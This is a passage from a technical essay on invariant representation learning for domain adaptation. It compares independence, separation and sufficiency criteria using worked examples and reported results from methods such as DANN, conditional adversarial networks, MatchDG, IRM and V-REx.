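*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) gives an example where alignment is perfect but the result is as bad as possible. The input is a single number x.

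- In the training environment, x is uniform on (−1, 0), and the label is 1 if x is above −1/2.
- In the test environment, x is uniform on (1, 2), and the label is 1 if x is below 3/2.

The rule that predicts 1 exactly when x lies between −1/2 and 3/2 is correct in both environments, so the joint error J is zero for any set of classifiers that includes it.

Now let the encoder add 1 to every negative x and subtract 1 from every positive x. In both environments Z is then uniform on (0, 1), so independence holds exactly, and any discriminator, MMD or CORAL penalty is zero. The labels, however, run in opposite directions. A training input of −0.2 becomes 0.8 and has label 1. A test input of 1.8 also becomes 0.8, and it has label 0. The same happens at every z: the correct label in one environment is the wrong label in the other. Whatever a classifier predicts at z, it is right in one environment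 and wrong in the other, so

training error + test error = 1.

A classifier that learns the training labels perfectly is wrong on every test input. The Ben-David bound still holds, but only because the encoder has raised J from 0 to 1.

The encoder loses no information within either environment, since we can recover x from z if we know which environment x came from. It fails because it pairs each training input with the wrong test input. An encoder that adds 1 to every negative x but replaces every positive x by 2 − x would pair them correctly. Z is then again uniform on (0, 1) in both environments, and the label is 1 when Z is above 1/2 in both. The two encoders have the same penalty and allow the same training error, so we can tell them apart only with test labels or an assumption that takes their place.

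Zhao and colleagues' encoder creates latent concept shift. The original inputs have none, because the two environments share no inputs. After encoding, the environment determines the label at each z, so if the environments are equally common, the latent concept shift is 0.693 nats, the maximum for a two-class problem.

### When label frequencies differ

In the counterexample both labels are equally common in both environments. If they are not, independence has a cost that no choice of encoder can avoid. For two classes, Zhao and colleagues prove that

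training error + test error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

whenever d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Here d_Y is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions of the two environments, and d_Z is the same quantity for the features. The divergence is in bits, so it runs from 0 to 1.

A classifier computes its predictions from the features Z, so the distribution of predictions cannot differ between environments by more than the distribution of Z does. If the label distributions differ by more than that, the classifier must predict some labels too often or too rarely in at least one environment, and so make errors there.

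Suppose that 10% of patients are ill in the training clinic and 50% in the test clinic. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these label distributions is 0.147 bits, so d_Y is 0.383. Under independence, d_Z is zero, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.147/2, or about 7%.

Counting the errors directly gives a much stronger bound. If the features have the same distribution in both clinics, a classifier must call the same share of patients ill in both. If that share is 10%, it matches the rate of disease in the training clinic, but at least 40% of the patients in the test clinic get the wrong label. A share of 50% moves those errors to the training clinic, and any share in between divides them. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 40%, the difference between the rates of disease. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest possible, and for their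 own counterexample it is zero although the errors add up to 1. However, their bound also covers partial alignment. For the two clinics, the joint error can be zero under this bound only if d_Z is at least 0.383, so the features must differ between the clinics at least as much as the labels do.

In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) extend the bound to any number of classes. They also observe that when label frequencies differ, even a perfect classifier's output violates independence, and they propose aligning the features within each class instead. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on digit images from data sets with different label frequencies, and found that its test accuracy rose quickly and then declined as training continued.

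### Support and invertibility

Johansson and colleagues object to independence even when the label probabilities for each full input are the same in every environment. They first argue that independence is stricter than generalisation requires. Suppose an old camera took 90% of the training photographs and 10% of the test photographs, and a new camera took the rest. Features that reveal the camera violate independence, but the training data include photographs from both cameras, so a model can learn to label both kinds.

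If the model is wrong on 2% of the old camera's photographs and 10% of the new camera's, its training error is 2.8%. We can estimate its test error by weighting each training photograph by its camera's share of the test data divided by that camera's share of the training data. The weight is 0.1/0.9 for the old camera and 0.9/0.1 for the new one, and the weighted error is 9.2%, which is exactly the error on the test mix. A learner can minimise this weighted error without aligning the feature distributions of the two cameras. But each new-camera photograph counts nine times, so the estimate is noisy when there are few of them.

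The important property here is support, the range of inputs that can occur. If the training data cover every input that can occur in testing, the frequencies need not match. MMD can even rank problems in the wrong order. In an illustration by Johansson and colleagues, MMD is smaller for a pair of distributions in which the training data miss part of the test data than for a pair in which they cover all of it.

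Their second point concerns encoders that discard information. An encoder is invertible if one can recover the input from the features. Johansson and colleagues replace the Ben-David bound with one of the form

test error ≤ weighted training error + (lack of support) + (excess information loss).

The lack of support is the share of test data that falls where training data are scarce, minus the same share of training data. If 5% of the test photographs came from a third camera absent from training, this term would be 0.05. The excess information loss is how much more the encoder's omissions hurt prediction in the test environment than in the training environment. It is zero for an invertible encoder, and measuring it requires test labels.

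Reducing one of these last two terms can increase the other. If training and test inputs do not overlap, an invertible encoder cannot make their representations overlap. To create overlap, the encoder has to merge distinct inputs, and whether it merged the right ones depends on the term that nobody can observe. In the counterexample of Zhao and colleagues, the encoder merges the wrong inputs, sending −0.2 and 1.8 to the same point. Johansson and colleagues suggest keeping encoders close to invertible, for example by adding a penalty when a second network cannot reconstruct the input from Z. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this keeps the excess loss small.

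### When alignment can help

None of this makes alignment useless. Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces J with the average difference between the training and test labelling rules:

test error ≤ training error + (distance between inputs) + (difference between labelling rules).

If the labelling rule is the same in both environments, the last term is zero, and low training error and matching distributions are enough. An encoder benefits from this only if the rule, written as a function of Z, is the same in both environments. The counterexample shows that a stable rule for the original inputs does not guarantee this.

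A simple example shows how alignment can help. Suppose a program reads two numbers from each photograph, a lesion score x and the brightness b of the blank border around the retina. In the training clinic, b is always 0, and x is 0 for healthy patients and 1 for ill ones. The camera in the test clinic adds 1 to both numbers, so b is always 1, and x is 1 for healthy patients and 2 for ill ones. In both clinics, 20% of patients are ill.

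An encoder of the form z = x − cb fits the training labels perfectly for any number c, because b is always 0 in training. But with c = 0, a classifier that calls patients ill when z exceeds 0.5 is wrong about every healthy patient in the test clinic, an error of 80%. Unlabelled photographs from the test clinic are enough to choose c, because the features have the same distribution in both clinics only when c = 1, which also reduces the test error to zero.

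This success depends on the rates of disease. Suppose that 80% of patients in the test clinic are ill, and that a more flexible encoder can also use z = 2 − x whenever b is 1. This maps the ill test patients to 0, where the healthy training patients are, and the healthy test patients to 1. The two feature distributions then match exactly, but every test prediction is wrong. The correct encoder, with c = 1, violates independence, so a strong independence penalty favours the wrong encoder.

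If half of the patients are ill in both clinics, both encoders satisfy independence and the penalty does not favour either. Matching label frequencies are therefore not enough to ensure that z means the same thing in both clinics. Restricting the encoder can ensure this, as the form x − cb does here. In the crescent experiment, both labels were equally common in both environments, and it presumably helped that a rotation of 35 degrees left most of each crescent closer to its counterpart than to the other crescent.

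Knowing how the data arose can also justify the assumption. Independence is the appropriate criterion in one family of causal structures, which Wang and Veitch call confounded-outcome.

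## Separation: the same distribution of features within each class

Separation, I(E;Z|Y) = 0, lets the features differ between environments, but only as far as differences in label frequencies explain. Among ill patients, the features must have the same distribution in every clinic, and likewise among healthy patients. The overall distribution of features in clinic e is then

p(z|e) = p(z|ill) × p(ill|e) + p(z|healthy) × p(healthy|e),

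so the clinic affects it only through the rate of disease.

Suppose a program marks photographs that seem to show a lesion. At every clinic, it marks the photographs of 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. In clinic A 10% of patients are ill, and in clinic B 30%, so the program marks 26% of photographs in A and 38% in B. This feature violates independence, because it carries 0.008 nats of information about the clinic if the clinics are equally large, but it satisfies separation. If the program instead marked 60% of ill patients in A and 80% in B, perhaps because B had a sharper camera, separation would fail, since the rates of disease could not explain that difference.

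This freedom lets the share of marked patients who are ill differ between A and B. It is 31% in A and 63% in B, so a classifier that learned from A gives the wrong probabilities in B.

### How much concept shift remains

Federici and colleagues put a limit on this cost. Proposition 5 in their paper states that if selection into training depends only on the environment, the label and chance, then

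I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y;T) + I(E;Z|Y).

The left side is the latent concept shift. I(Y;T) measures label shift, the change in label frequencies between training and test, which no encoder can affect. A separation penalty reduces the last term.

The proof starts by splitting the information that T carries about features and label together in two ways:

I(Z;T) + I(Y;T|Z) = I(Y;T) + I(Z;T|Y).

Since I(Z;T) is never negative, I(Y;T|Z) is at most the right side. Among examples with the same label, T can depend on the features only through the environment, so I(Z;T|Y) is at most I(E;Z|Y).

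If a model is trained on patients from clinic A and tested on equally many from clinic B, the label shift is 0.032 nats and the separation term is zero, so the bound is 0.032 nats. The true latent concept shift is 0.024 nats. If both clinics had the same rate of disease, the bound and the latent concept shift would both be zero.

The corresponding guarantee for sufficiency holds only if selection does not depend on the label. A hospital that recruited extra ill patients for its training set would break that condition but not the one for separation. But separation, like the other criteria, has to hold beyond the training environments.

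### Correcting for label frequencies

Anyone who knows how common each label is in the test environment can remove the remaining shift. Under separation, p(z|y) is the same in training and test, so Bayes' rule gives

p_train(y|z) ∝ p(z|y) × p_train(y) and p_test(y|z) ∝ p(z|y) × p_test(y),

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1". Eliminating p(z|y) leaves

p_test(y|z) ∝ p_train(y|z) × p_test(y) / p_train(y).

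A classifier trained in clinic A gives a marked patient odds of 4 to 9 of being ill, or 31%. Ill patients are three times as common in clinic B as in A (0.3/0.1), and healthy patients are 0.78 times as common (0.7/0.9). Multiplying the 4 by the first ratio and the 9 by the second gives odds of 12 to 7, or 63%, which is the correct probability for B.

Here the correction also changes the decisions. Without the correction, a classifier that calls patients ill when their probability of illness exceeds 50% calls nobody in B ill, so it is wrong about 30% of patients. With the correction, it calls every marked patient ill and is wrong about 20% of patients. It misses the illness in 6% of all patients and wrongly calls 14% ill.

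The correction is exact wherever training and test features overlap, if separation holds between the training and test data and the classifier has learned the training probabilities exactly. It also needs the class frequencies in the test data, which must come from an outside source. Bounos, Groisman and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem*, point out that the local incidence of a disease may be known even in a hospital that has never used the diagnostic test.

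### Penalties computed class by class

To enforce separation, a method has to compare environments within each class. *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) does this through adversarial training with a separate discriminator for each class. For example, the discriminator for the class "ill" receives only the features of ill patients.

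When a class is small, its discriminator can memorise the few examples it has. Li and colleagues therefore add one more discriminator for all classes together, and weight the examples so that every class counts equally in every environment. With L classes, an example with label y from environment e has the weight

1 / (L × p(y|e)).

In clinic A this is 5 for an ill patient and 0.56 for a healthy one. The weighted share of marked patients is then 50% in both clinics, so this discriminator finds no difference, whereas the discriminator in DANN would detect the difference between 26% and 38%. The full objective is

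(label loss) − λ × (losses of the class discriminators + loss of the weighted discriminator).

The weighted comparison would not be enough alone, because the equally weighted mixture would stay the same if the features of ill and healthy patients were swapped in one clinic. The class discriminators detect such a swap.

Li and colleagues also balance the classes when they train the classifier, which suits a test environment where all classes are equally common. They argue that predictions remain reliable in an unbalanced environment if features and labels are closely related. This is true of a mark that appears on 99% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. Balanced training gives a marked patient a 99% probability of illness, which is close to the correct figure of 92% in clinic A. For the weaker lesion mark, the two figures are 80% and 31%, so the correction is still necessary.

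A common simplification, also called a conditional domain-adversarial neural network (CDANN), gives a single discriminator the label along with the features. In that case

I(E;Z|Y) = H(E|Y) − (lowest possible discriminator loss).

The baseline for the discriminator's loss is H(E|Y), which can be lower than H(E). If the clinics are equally large, 75% of ill patients attend B, so a discriminator given only the label already does better than chance. Separation then corresponds to a loss of 0.661 nats rather than 0.693.

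Class-conditional MMD computes the ordinary discrepancy within each class and averages the results. For the lesion mark, the squared discrepancy with a linear kernel is 0.0144 between the clinics as a whole, and zero within each class. Each training batch must therefore contain enough examples of every class from every environment. With 10 classes and 5 environments, a batch of 100 examples averages only two for each combination. The method also cannot handle a continuous label, such as blood pressure, without first dividing it into ranges.

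CIRCE, a kernel penalty that Pogodin and colleagues proposed in 2022, works without dividing the data by class. Before the encoder is trained, a regression predicts the environment (more exactly, kernel functions of it) from the label. The penalty then measures the covariance between the regression's residuals and functions of the features and the label. If clinic A is coded as 0 and clinic B as 1, the regression predicts 0.75 for an ill patient, so the residual is 0.25 for an ill patient in B and −0.75 for one in A. If separation holds, these residuals average to zero among marked ill patients and among unmarked ones.

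*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) uses a class-by-class kernel penalty for a different purpose. The network learns one representation that should be stable and another that may be specific to the training environments. The penalty makes the two independent within each class and environment. The paper uses it because an invariant representation can still miss some of the stable features. The penalty, together with a requirement that the two representations jointly keep all the information about the label, is meant to collect the missing features in the stable representation.

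### An exact solution for Gaussian data

Bounos and colleagues show that residuals are enough to solve the problem exactly when the data are Gaussian and the encoder is linear. They use a confounder S, such as a patient's age, instead of an environment label. S affects the input, and its correlation with the label Y changes between environments. They require Z to be independent of S given Y. One training environment can be enough if S varies within it.

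Their example has two inputs:

X₁ = S + noise and X₂ = Y − S + noise.

The sum X₁ + X₂ equals the label plus noise, so it satisfies the requirement. Suppose Y, S and both noise terms have variance 1, and Y and S have correlation 0.9 in training. Ordinary least-squares regression on both inputs has a mean squared error of 0.58 in training. The error rises to 1.11 in a test environment where the correlation is zero, which is worse than always predicting the average label. A regression on the sum has an error of 0.67 in both environments.

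Bounos and colleagues find such a combination as follows, for a single label and a single confounder.

1. Regress S on Y and keep the residual, the part of S that the label does not predict. For Gaussian data, Z is independent of S given Y exactly when Z is uncorrelated with this residual.
2. Standardise the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Compute the vector c of their covariances with the label, and the vector r of their covariances with the standardised residual.
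3. Choose the vector a of length 1 that maximises (1 − λ)(a·c)² / Var(Y) − λ(a·r)², and set Z = a·X.

The best a is the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from c and r, so the method needs no discriminator or gradual training. At λ = 0 it gives the least-squares prediction, and as λ approaches 1 it enforces separation.

Apart from a constant, the residual is the solution to an optimal transport problem, because it makes S independent of Y while moving the values of S by the smallest average squared distance. This definition also applies to non-Gaussian data, but there a lack of dependence on the altered S no longer guarantees separation. If S was not recorded, another variable can replace it, provided that variable affects the input only through S and Y and covaries with every component of S given the label.

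In 2,377 simulated pairs of training and test distributions, this method had the lowest test error in 42.9% of cases, least squares in 37.9%, and anchor regression, which penalises the part of the prediction error that the recorded variables explain, in 19.2%. Bounos and colleagues chose the penalty weights by test error, so these figures assume ideal tuning that a user could not expect in practice. Least squares tended to do best when training and test were similar. In a further simulation, where the relation between S and Y partly carried over to the test environment, the best λ was 0.84, so complete separation discarded some useful information.

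### Adaptation with unknown label frequencies

Without test labels, a method for domain adaptation cannot compare training and test features class by class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues work around this with a condition called generalised label shift, which holds when the representation Z has the same distribution within each class in training and test. Ordinary label shift requires this of the raw inputs, which fails when, for example, the training images are computer renderings and the test images are photographs.

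Under generalised label shift, for any classifier that uses Z,

training error + test error ≤ 2 × (highest error rate of any class in training).

Each class has the same error rate in both environments. The total error is an average of these rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Unlike independence, generalised label shift therefore allows zero error in both environments even when their label frequencies differ.

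The method weights each training example by w_y = p_test(y) / p_train(y). If generalised label shift holds, the weighted training features have the same overall distribution as the test features. The discriminator can compare these two distributions without test labels.

The weights themselves come from the classifier's predictions. In clinic A, 8% of all patients are ill and marked, and 18% are healthy and marked. In clinic B the program marks 38% of patients. Treating a mark as a prediction of illness gives

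0.08 × w_ill + 0.18 × w_healthy = 0.38,

and the unmarked patients give

0.02 × w_ill + 0.72 × w_healthy = 0.62.

The solution is 3 and 0.78, the same ratios as in the Bayes correction. Solving such equations directly can be unstable when the shares are estimated, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues use least squares with non-negative weights and update the weights after each pass through the data.

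The weighted version of DANN was tested on standard data sets, and again after 70% of the training images from half of the classes were discarded to make the label frequencies differ more. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. VisDA has synthetic training images and real test images, and Office-Home has pictures of everyday objects in several styles.

| Data | No adaptation | DANN | Weighted DANN |
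|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 |
| Digits, images discarded | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 |
| VisDA | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 |
| VisDA, images discarded | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 |
| Office-Home, images discarded | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 |

The gains are small on the original data, where label frequencies are similar, and large where the frequencies differ. On the altered Office-Home data, ordinary alignment was hardly better than no adaptation. Across 100 digit tasks with various label frequencies, the weighted version did better on every task, by 6.6 percentage points on average. The gain was smaller, 2.3 points, for a method whose discriminator already receives the classifier's predictions along with the features.

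In an experiment with the true weights, weighting only the classifier's loss raised DANN's accuracy on the altered digits from 83.2% to 84.5%, while weighting only the discriminator's loss raised it to 94.4%. DANN's main fault was therefore that it aligned unweighted features, as the theory predicts. All these accuracies are each method's best during training, and finding that best requires test labels. This probably favours plain DANN, whose accuracy fell later in training.

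Matching the weighted distributions does not guarantee generalised label shift. The earlier encoder that swaps ill and healthy patients, when 20% are ill in training and 80% in testing, is a counterexample. The classifier predicts that 20% of the test patients are ill, so the estimated weights are all 1 and the discriminator still cannot distinguish training features from test features. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching is enough if the features form a separate cluster for each class and these clusters are the same in training and test. The swap breaks this condition, but detecting this requires test labels.

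### A stable feature that varies within a class

Enforcing separation can also remove a feature the model should use. If most ill patients in one clinic have early disease and most in another have advanced disease, the number of lesions per ill patient differs between the clinics. Lesion counts then violate separation, although they are a genuine sign of the disease in both clinics.

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) constructs a case in which this leads to the wrong choice. A stable quantity s determines the label, which is 1 when s is at least 0. The model receives x₁ = s + a and x₂ = a, where a is an offset that is constant within each environment.

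| Environment | a | s when the label is 1 | s when the label is 0 | x₁ when the label is 1 | x₁ when the label is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All the distributions are uniform. In training, the offset exactly cancels the change in s, so x₁ satisfies separation and a threshold of 1.5 classifies every example correctly. In the test environment, the same threshold correctly classifies only a quarter of the examples with label 1, and accuracy is 62.5% if the labels are equally common. Any threshold between 1 and 2 fits the training data, but the best of them reaches only 75% accuracy in testing. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers s and gives the correct label in every environment, but it violates separation.

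The problem also arises without this contrived cancellation. Federici and colleagues made a version of Coloured MNIST in which high digits make up 40% of the images in one training environment and 80% in the other. Because the label is only a noisy copy of the digit group, the proportion of high digits within each label also differs between the environments. The separation penalty is six times as large for the digit group, which is the stable feature, as for colour (0.048 against 0.008 nats). In experiments on these data, separation did no better than an information bottleneck. When the researchers instead varied the label frequencies and drew the digits from the label in the same way in every environment, the digit group satisfied separation exactly.

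A second experiment by Mahajan and colleagues is weaker evidence for this objection. Its data have a simple linear feature, whose relation to the label changes between environments, and a stable feature. Bands of the stable feature's values alternate between the classes. Test accuracy was 57.6% for ERM, 55.9% for CDANN and 58.9% for class-conditional MMD. The stable feature had a similar distribution within each class in both training environments, so variation within classes cannot explain the failure. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the network learns the linear feature first because it is simpler, then keeps it by shifting its values until they satisfy the penalty.

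### Matching objects instead of classes

Mahajan and colleagues propose to compare objects instead of classes. An object here is a set of inputs that share the same stable features, such as photographs of one patient by two cameras. The features should be the same for every photograph of that patient, and two ill patients may differ as much as they like. The objective is

(label loss) + λ × (total distance between features of the same object in different environments).

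In the example above, an object with s = 1.5 has x₁ = 2.5 in the first training environment and 3.5 in the second, so the penalty excludes x₁. The distance is zero for x₁ − x₂, but it is also zero for a constant representation, so the label loss is still necessary.

Matching requires pairs of inputs known to come from the same object. In the data with bands, matching examples that shared the same value of the stable feature raised accuracy to 77.8%, but this used information that the other methods did not have. People can obtain such pairs by recording the same object under several conditions, or by rotating or recolouring an image to make altered copies. Altered copies only teach the network to ignore changes that a programmer can imitate.

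When the pairs are unknown, the MatchDG algorithm estimates them. It begins with random pairs of examples from the same class but different environments, and trains an encoder to bring the members of each pair together and push different classes apart. Periodically, it replaces each partner with the nearest example of the same class in another environment. A second stage trains the classifier with the resulting pairs. The algorithm assumes that stable features are closer within a class than between classes.

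Mahajan and colleagues tested it on rotated digits, where the true pairs are known because each environment contains the same digits at a different angle. The test angles were 0 and 90 degrees.

| Training angles | ERM | Random pairs within a class | MatchDG | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees | 93.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| 30 and 45 degrees | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |

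Good pairs matter most when there are few environments. Only 29% of the pairs that MatchDG found on these digits were true matches, which could explain the gap between the last two columns.

Chest X-rays from three collections were harder. Mahajan and colleagues shifted every healthy training image downwards, but no test images, to create a spurious correlation. Compared with ERM, MatchDG changed accuracy by +3.1, −1.9 and −0.2 percentage points, depending on which collection served as the test environment. Adding altered copies of the images as known pairs changed these figures to +9.2, −0.3 and +4.2, so most of the improvement came from known pairs rather than guessed ones.

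## Sufficiency: the same prediction rule in every environment

Sufficiency, I(E;Y|Z) = 0, requires only that the features imply the same probability of illness in both clinics. The features may still be more common in one clinic than in the other, even among ill patients.

Suppose Z records whether a patient has high blood sugar. In every clinic, 40% of patients with high blood sugar have the eye disease, compared with 5% of other patients. High blood sugar affects 20% of patients in clinic C and 60% in clinic D, so the rate of disease is 12% in C and 26% in D. Z violates independence, because high blood sugar is more common in D. It also violates separation, because 67% of ill patients in C have high blood sugar, compared with 92% in D. Yet a model that predicts a 40% risk for patients with high blood sugar and 5% for the others is correct in both clinics. Unlike a model that uses the lesion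 mark, it needs no correction for the rate of disease.

### Invariant causal prediction

Blood sugar works here because it is a cause of the disease, and a cause often has the same effect everywhere. In 2016 Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into invariant causal prediction, a method that searches for the label's direct causes. As Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski explain in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), the method assumes that environments may change any part of the process that generates the data except the mechanism by which these causes produce the label.

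1. Choose a subset of the input variables.
2. In each environment, fit a regression of the label on that subset.
3. Accept the subset if the regression errors have the same distribution in every environment.
4. Repeat for all subsets, and keep the variables that appear in every accepted subset.

With 20 variables there are about a million subsets. The method also needs inputs that could be causes, and a single pixel does not cause a disease. Arjovsky and colleagues give both reasons for seeking a different method for images, and illustrate the problem with two inputs:

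X₁ = noise, Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise.

The first two noise terms have variance σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The noise in X₂ always has variance 1. X₁ is a cause of the label and X₂ is an effect of it. The table gives the best regression coefficients in each environment, with the mean squared error in brackets.

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
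| X₁ | 1 (10) | 1 (20) |
| X₂ | 0.952 (0.95) | 0.976 (0.98) |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 (0.91) | 0.048 and 0.952 (0.95) |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments. It also has by far the largest error, so ERM relies mainly on X₂. That fails in an environment where X₂ no longer follows the label, for instance because an instrument is stuck at a fixed value.

Invariant causal prediction rejects X₁ in this example because the errors have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Strictly, this difference means that X₁ also violates sufficiency. Only the average label given X₁ is the same in both environments, which is the weaker condition that Arjovsky and colleagues adopt.

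### What the criterion guarantees

Proposition 4 of Federici and colleagues states that if selection into training depends only on the environment and chance, then

I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(E;Y|Z).

The left side is the latent concept shift. The proof starts from the fact that E and T together carry at least as much information about the label as T alone:

I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y;E,T|Z) = I(Y;E|Z) + I(Y;T|Z,E).

Within a given environment, T depends only on chance, so the last term is zero. Unlike the limit for separation, this limit has no term for label shift, so perfect sufficiency removes latent concept shift entirely.

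However, the right side of the proposition covers all environments, including the test environment. For the colour in Coloured MNIST, it is 0.290 nats when the three environments are equally common, just above the latent concept shift of 0.283 nats. It is 0.010 nats in the two training environments alone, so a learner who took this value as the limit would underestimate the shift by a factor of 28.

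Federici and colleagues therefore attach two conditions to the result. A sufficient representation must exist, and sufficiency in the training environments must imply sufficiency in every environment.

### When no representation is sufficient

A constant representation always satisfies independence and separation, but it satisfies sufficiency only if the label has the same distribution in every environment. When the distribution differs, there may be no representation that satisfies sufficiency, not even a useless one.

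This happens in the version of Coloured MNIST in which Federici and colleagues varied the label frequencies. Label 1 makes up 40% of the images in the first training environment and 80% in the second, and a high digit multiplies the odds of label 1 by 3 in both. The odds therefore rise from 2:3 to 2:1 in the first environment and from 4:1 to 12:1 in the second, so the probability of label 1 given a high digit is 67% in the first and 92% in the second.

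| What Z keeps | Violation of sufficiency in training | Latent concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and digit group | 0.037 | 0.238 |
| Colour | 0.044 | 0.306 |
| Digit group | 0.048 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.063 | 0 |

All figures are in nats. Of these four encoders, the whole image violates sufficiency least and has the lowest training loss. A sufficiency penalty of any strength therefore favours the same encoder as ERM, although the digit group is the one without latent concept shift. In the version of the data where the environment changes the digits and the label depends on the digit, the digit group satisfies sufficiency exactly.

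### Calibration in every environment

In fairness research, sufficiency corresponds to calibration by group. If the groups are environments and the representation is a two-class model's predicted probability, sufficiency corresponds to calibration in every environment.

On Coloured MNIST, a model that uses only colour predicts the label with 85% confidence. It is calibrated on the pooled training data but not in either training environment, because colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. A model that uses only the digit's shape predicts with 75% confidence and is calibrated in both.

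In 2021, Wald and colleagues proposed training models to be calibrated in every training environment. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model that achieves this is free of spurious correlations. A practical advantage is that anyone with labelled data can check calibration by comparing predicted with observed rates in each environment.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the best-known method that aims at sufficiency. Arjovsky and colleagues look for an encoder Φ on which a single classifier w is the best possible in every training environment. With w∘Φ for the complete model, the problem is

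minimise the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,

subject to: in each environment e, no other classifier on Φ has a lower loss than w.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the best prediction at a point z is the average label there, so the constraint requires the average label given z to be the same in every environment where z occurs. If the label is 0 or 1, its average is the probability of label 1, and the constraint is equivalent to sufficiency. For a continuous label, the constraint is weaker than sufficiency because two distributions can have the same mean and different spreads, which is why X₁ satisfies the constraint in the example above.

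The problem has two levels because checking one encoder requires finding the best classifier on it in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty in three steps.

An obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and the best classifier for each environment, can push training away from the correct solution. In the two-input example, let the features be X₁ and cX₂, and let w use only X₁. As c shrinks towards 0, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient on cX₂, so the distance grows without limit. At c = 0, the correct solution, the distance drops to zero. Training by small steps would therefore move c away from 0.

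The gradient of the loss with respect to w avoids this, because it is zero exactly when w is the best linear classifier. In the example, the gradient's squared length is proportional to c²σ⁴, which falls smoothly to zero as c does.

A loophole remains. Dividing the features by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w at the number 1 and letting Φ produce the final output. The result is IRMv1, the version that people use in practice:

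minimise the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ × (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

The derivative shows whether multiplying all outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment e. For a two-class model with cross-entropy, it is the average of

(predicted probability − label) × (predicted log-odds),

which measures overconfidence. It is zero if the model is calibrated in that environment.

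For the ERM solution on Coloured MNIST, the derivative is −0.058 in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and +0.058 in the other, so the model is underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second. The penalty, which is the sum of the two squared derivatives, is only 0.0067. The digit rule has no penalty, but its summed loss is 0.416 higher, so it beats the ERM solution only when λ exceeds about 62.

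Arjovsky and colleagues report that IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test environment, where it scored far above ERM and about six percentage points below the network given only grey images. However, they chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. The result shows that suitable settings exist, but a user without test labels could not have found them that way.

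### Equal losses instead of equal classifiers

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) proposes making the loss itself similar across environments. The paper starts by minimising the worst loss over weighted combinations of the training environments, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.3 in one environment and 0.5 in another. With weights of −1 and 2, the combined loss is 0.7, which is the loss we would expect if the same change between environments happened again.

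Their simpler method, V-REx, penalises the variance of the losses:

minimise R_1 + … + R_m + β × Var(R_1, …, R_m).

*Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) points out that this formula does not follow from the extrapolation argument. Minimising the formula can still stop a model from relying on colour in Coloured MNIST. The colour rule has losses of 0.336 and 0.509 in the two training environments, while the digit rule has a loss of 0.562 in both. Once β exceeds about 37, the digit rule has the lower objective, even though its loss is higher in both environments.

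Equal losses require more than sufficiency. In the blood-sugar example, the model that predicts 40% and 5% is exactly right in both clinics, yet its loss is 0.29 in clinic C and 0.48 in clinic D, because D has more patients with high blood sugar and their condition is harder to predict. V-REx penalises this difference, which would disappear if the features also had the same distribution in both clinics. Federici and colleagues therefore classify V-REx as aiming at both sufficiency and independence.

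Equal losses do not guarantee sufficiency either. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the rule that predicts Y by X₂ has an error of 1 in both environments, so its variance penalty is zero. The causal rule has larger errors, 10 and 20. V-REx therefore selects the effect rather than the cause, however large β is. IRMv1 gets this example right because, with both environments in the training data, the only linear rules without a penalty are X₁ and the constant prediction of zero.

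Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a badly fitted environment from a noisy one, so IRM has the advantage when noise levels differ between environments. They also prove that equal losses can be enough to identify the causes of the label, but the proof assumes that the mechanism behind the label stays fixed, and here its noise changes.

V-REx has an advantage over IRM under covariate shift. If the label probabilities for each full input are the same in every environment, the whole input is already sufficient and IRM has nothing to remove. A model with limited capacity may still fit inputs poorly if they are rare in the pooled data, and V-REx counteracts this by penalising unequal losses across environments. Krueger and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed IRM on modified versions of Coloured MNIST and on simulated robotics tasks that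 combined covariate shift with spurious correlations.

### Solutions that IRMv1 wrongly accepts

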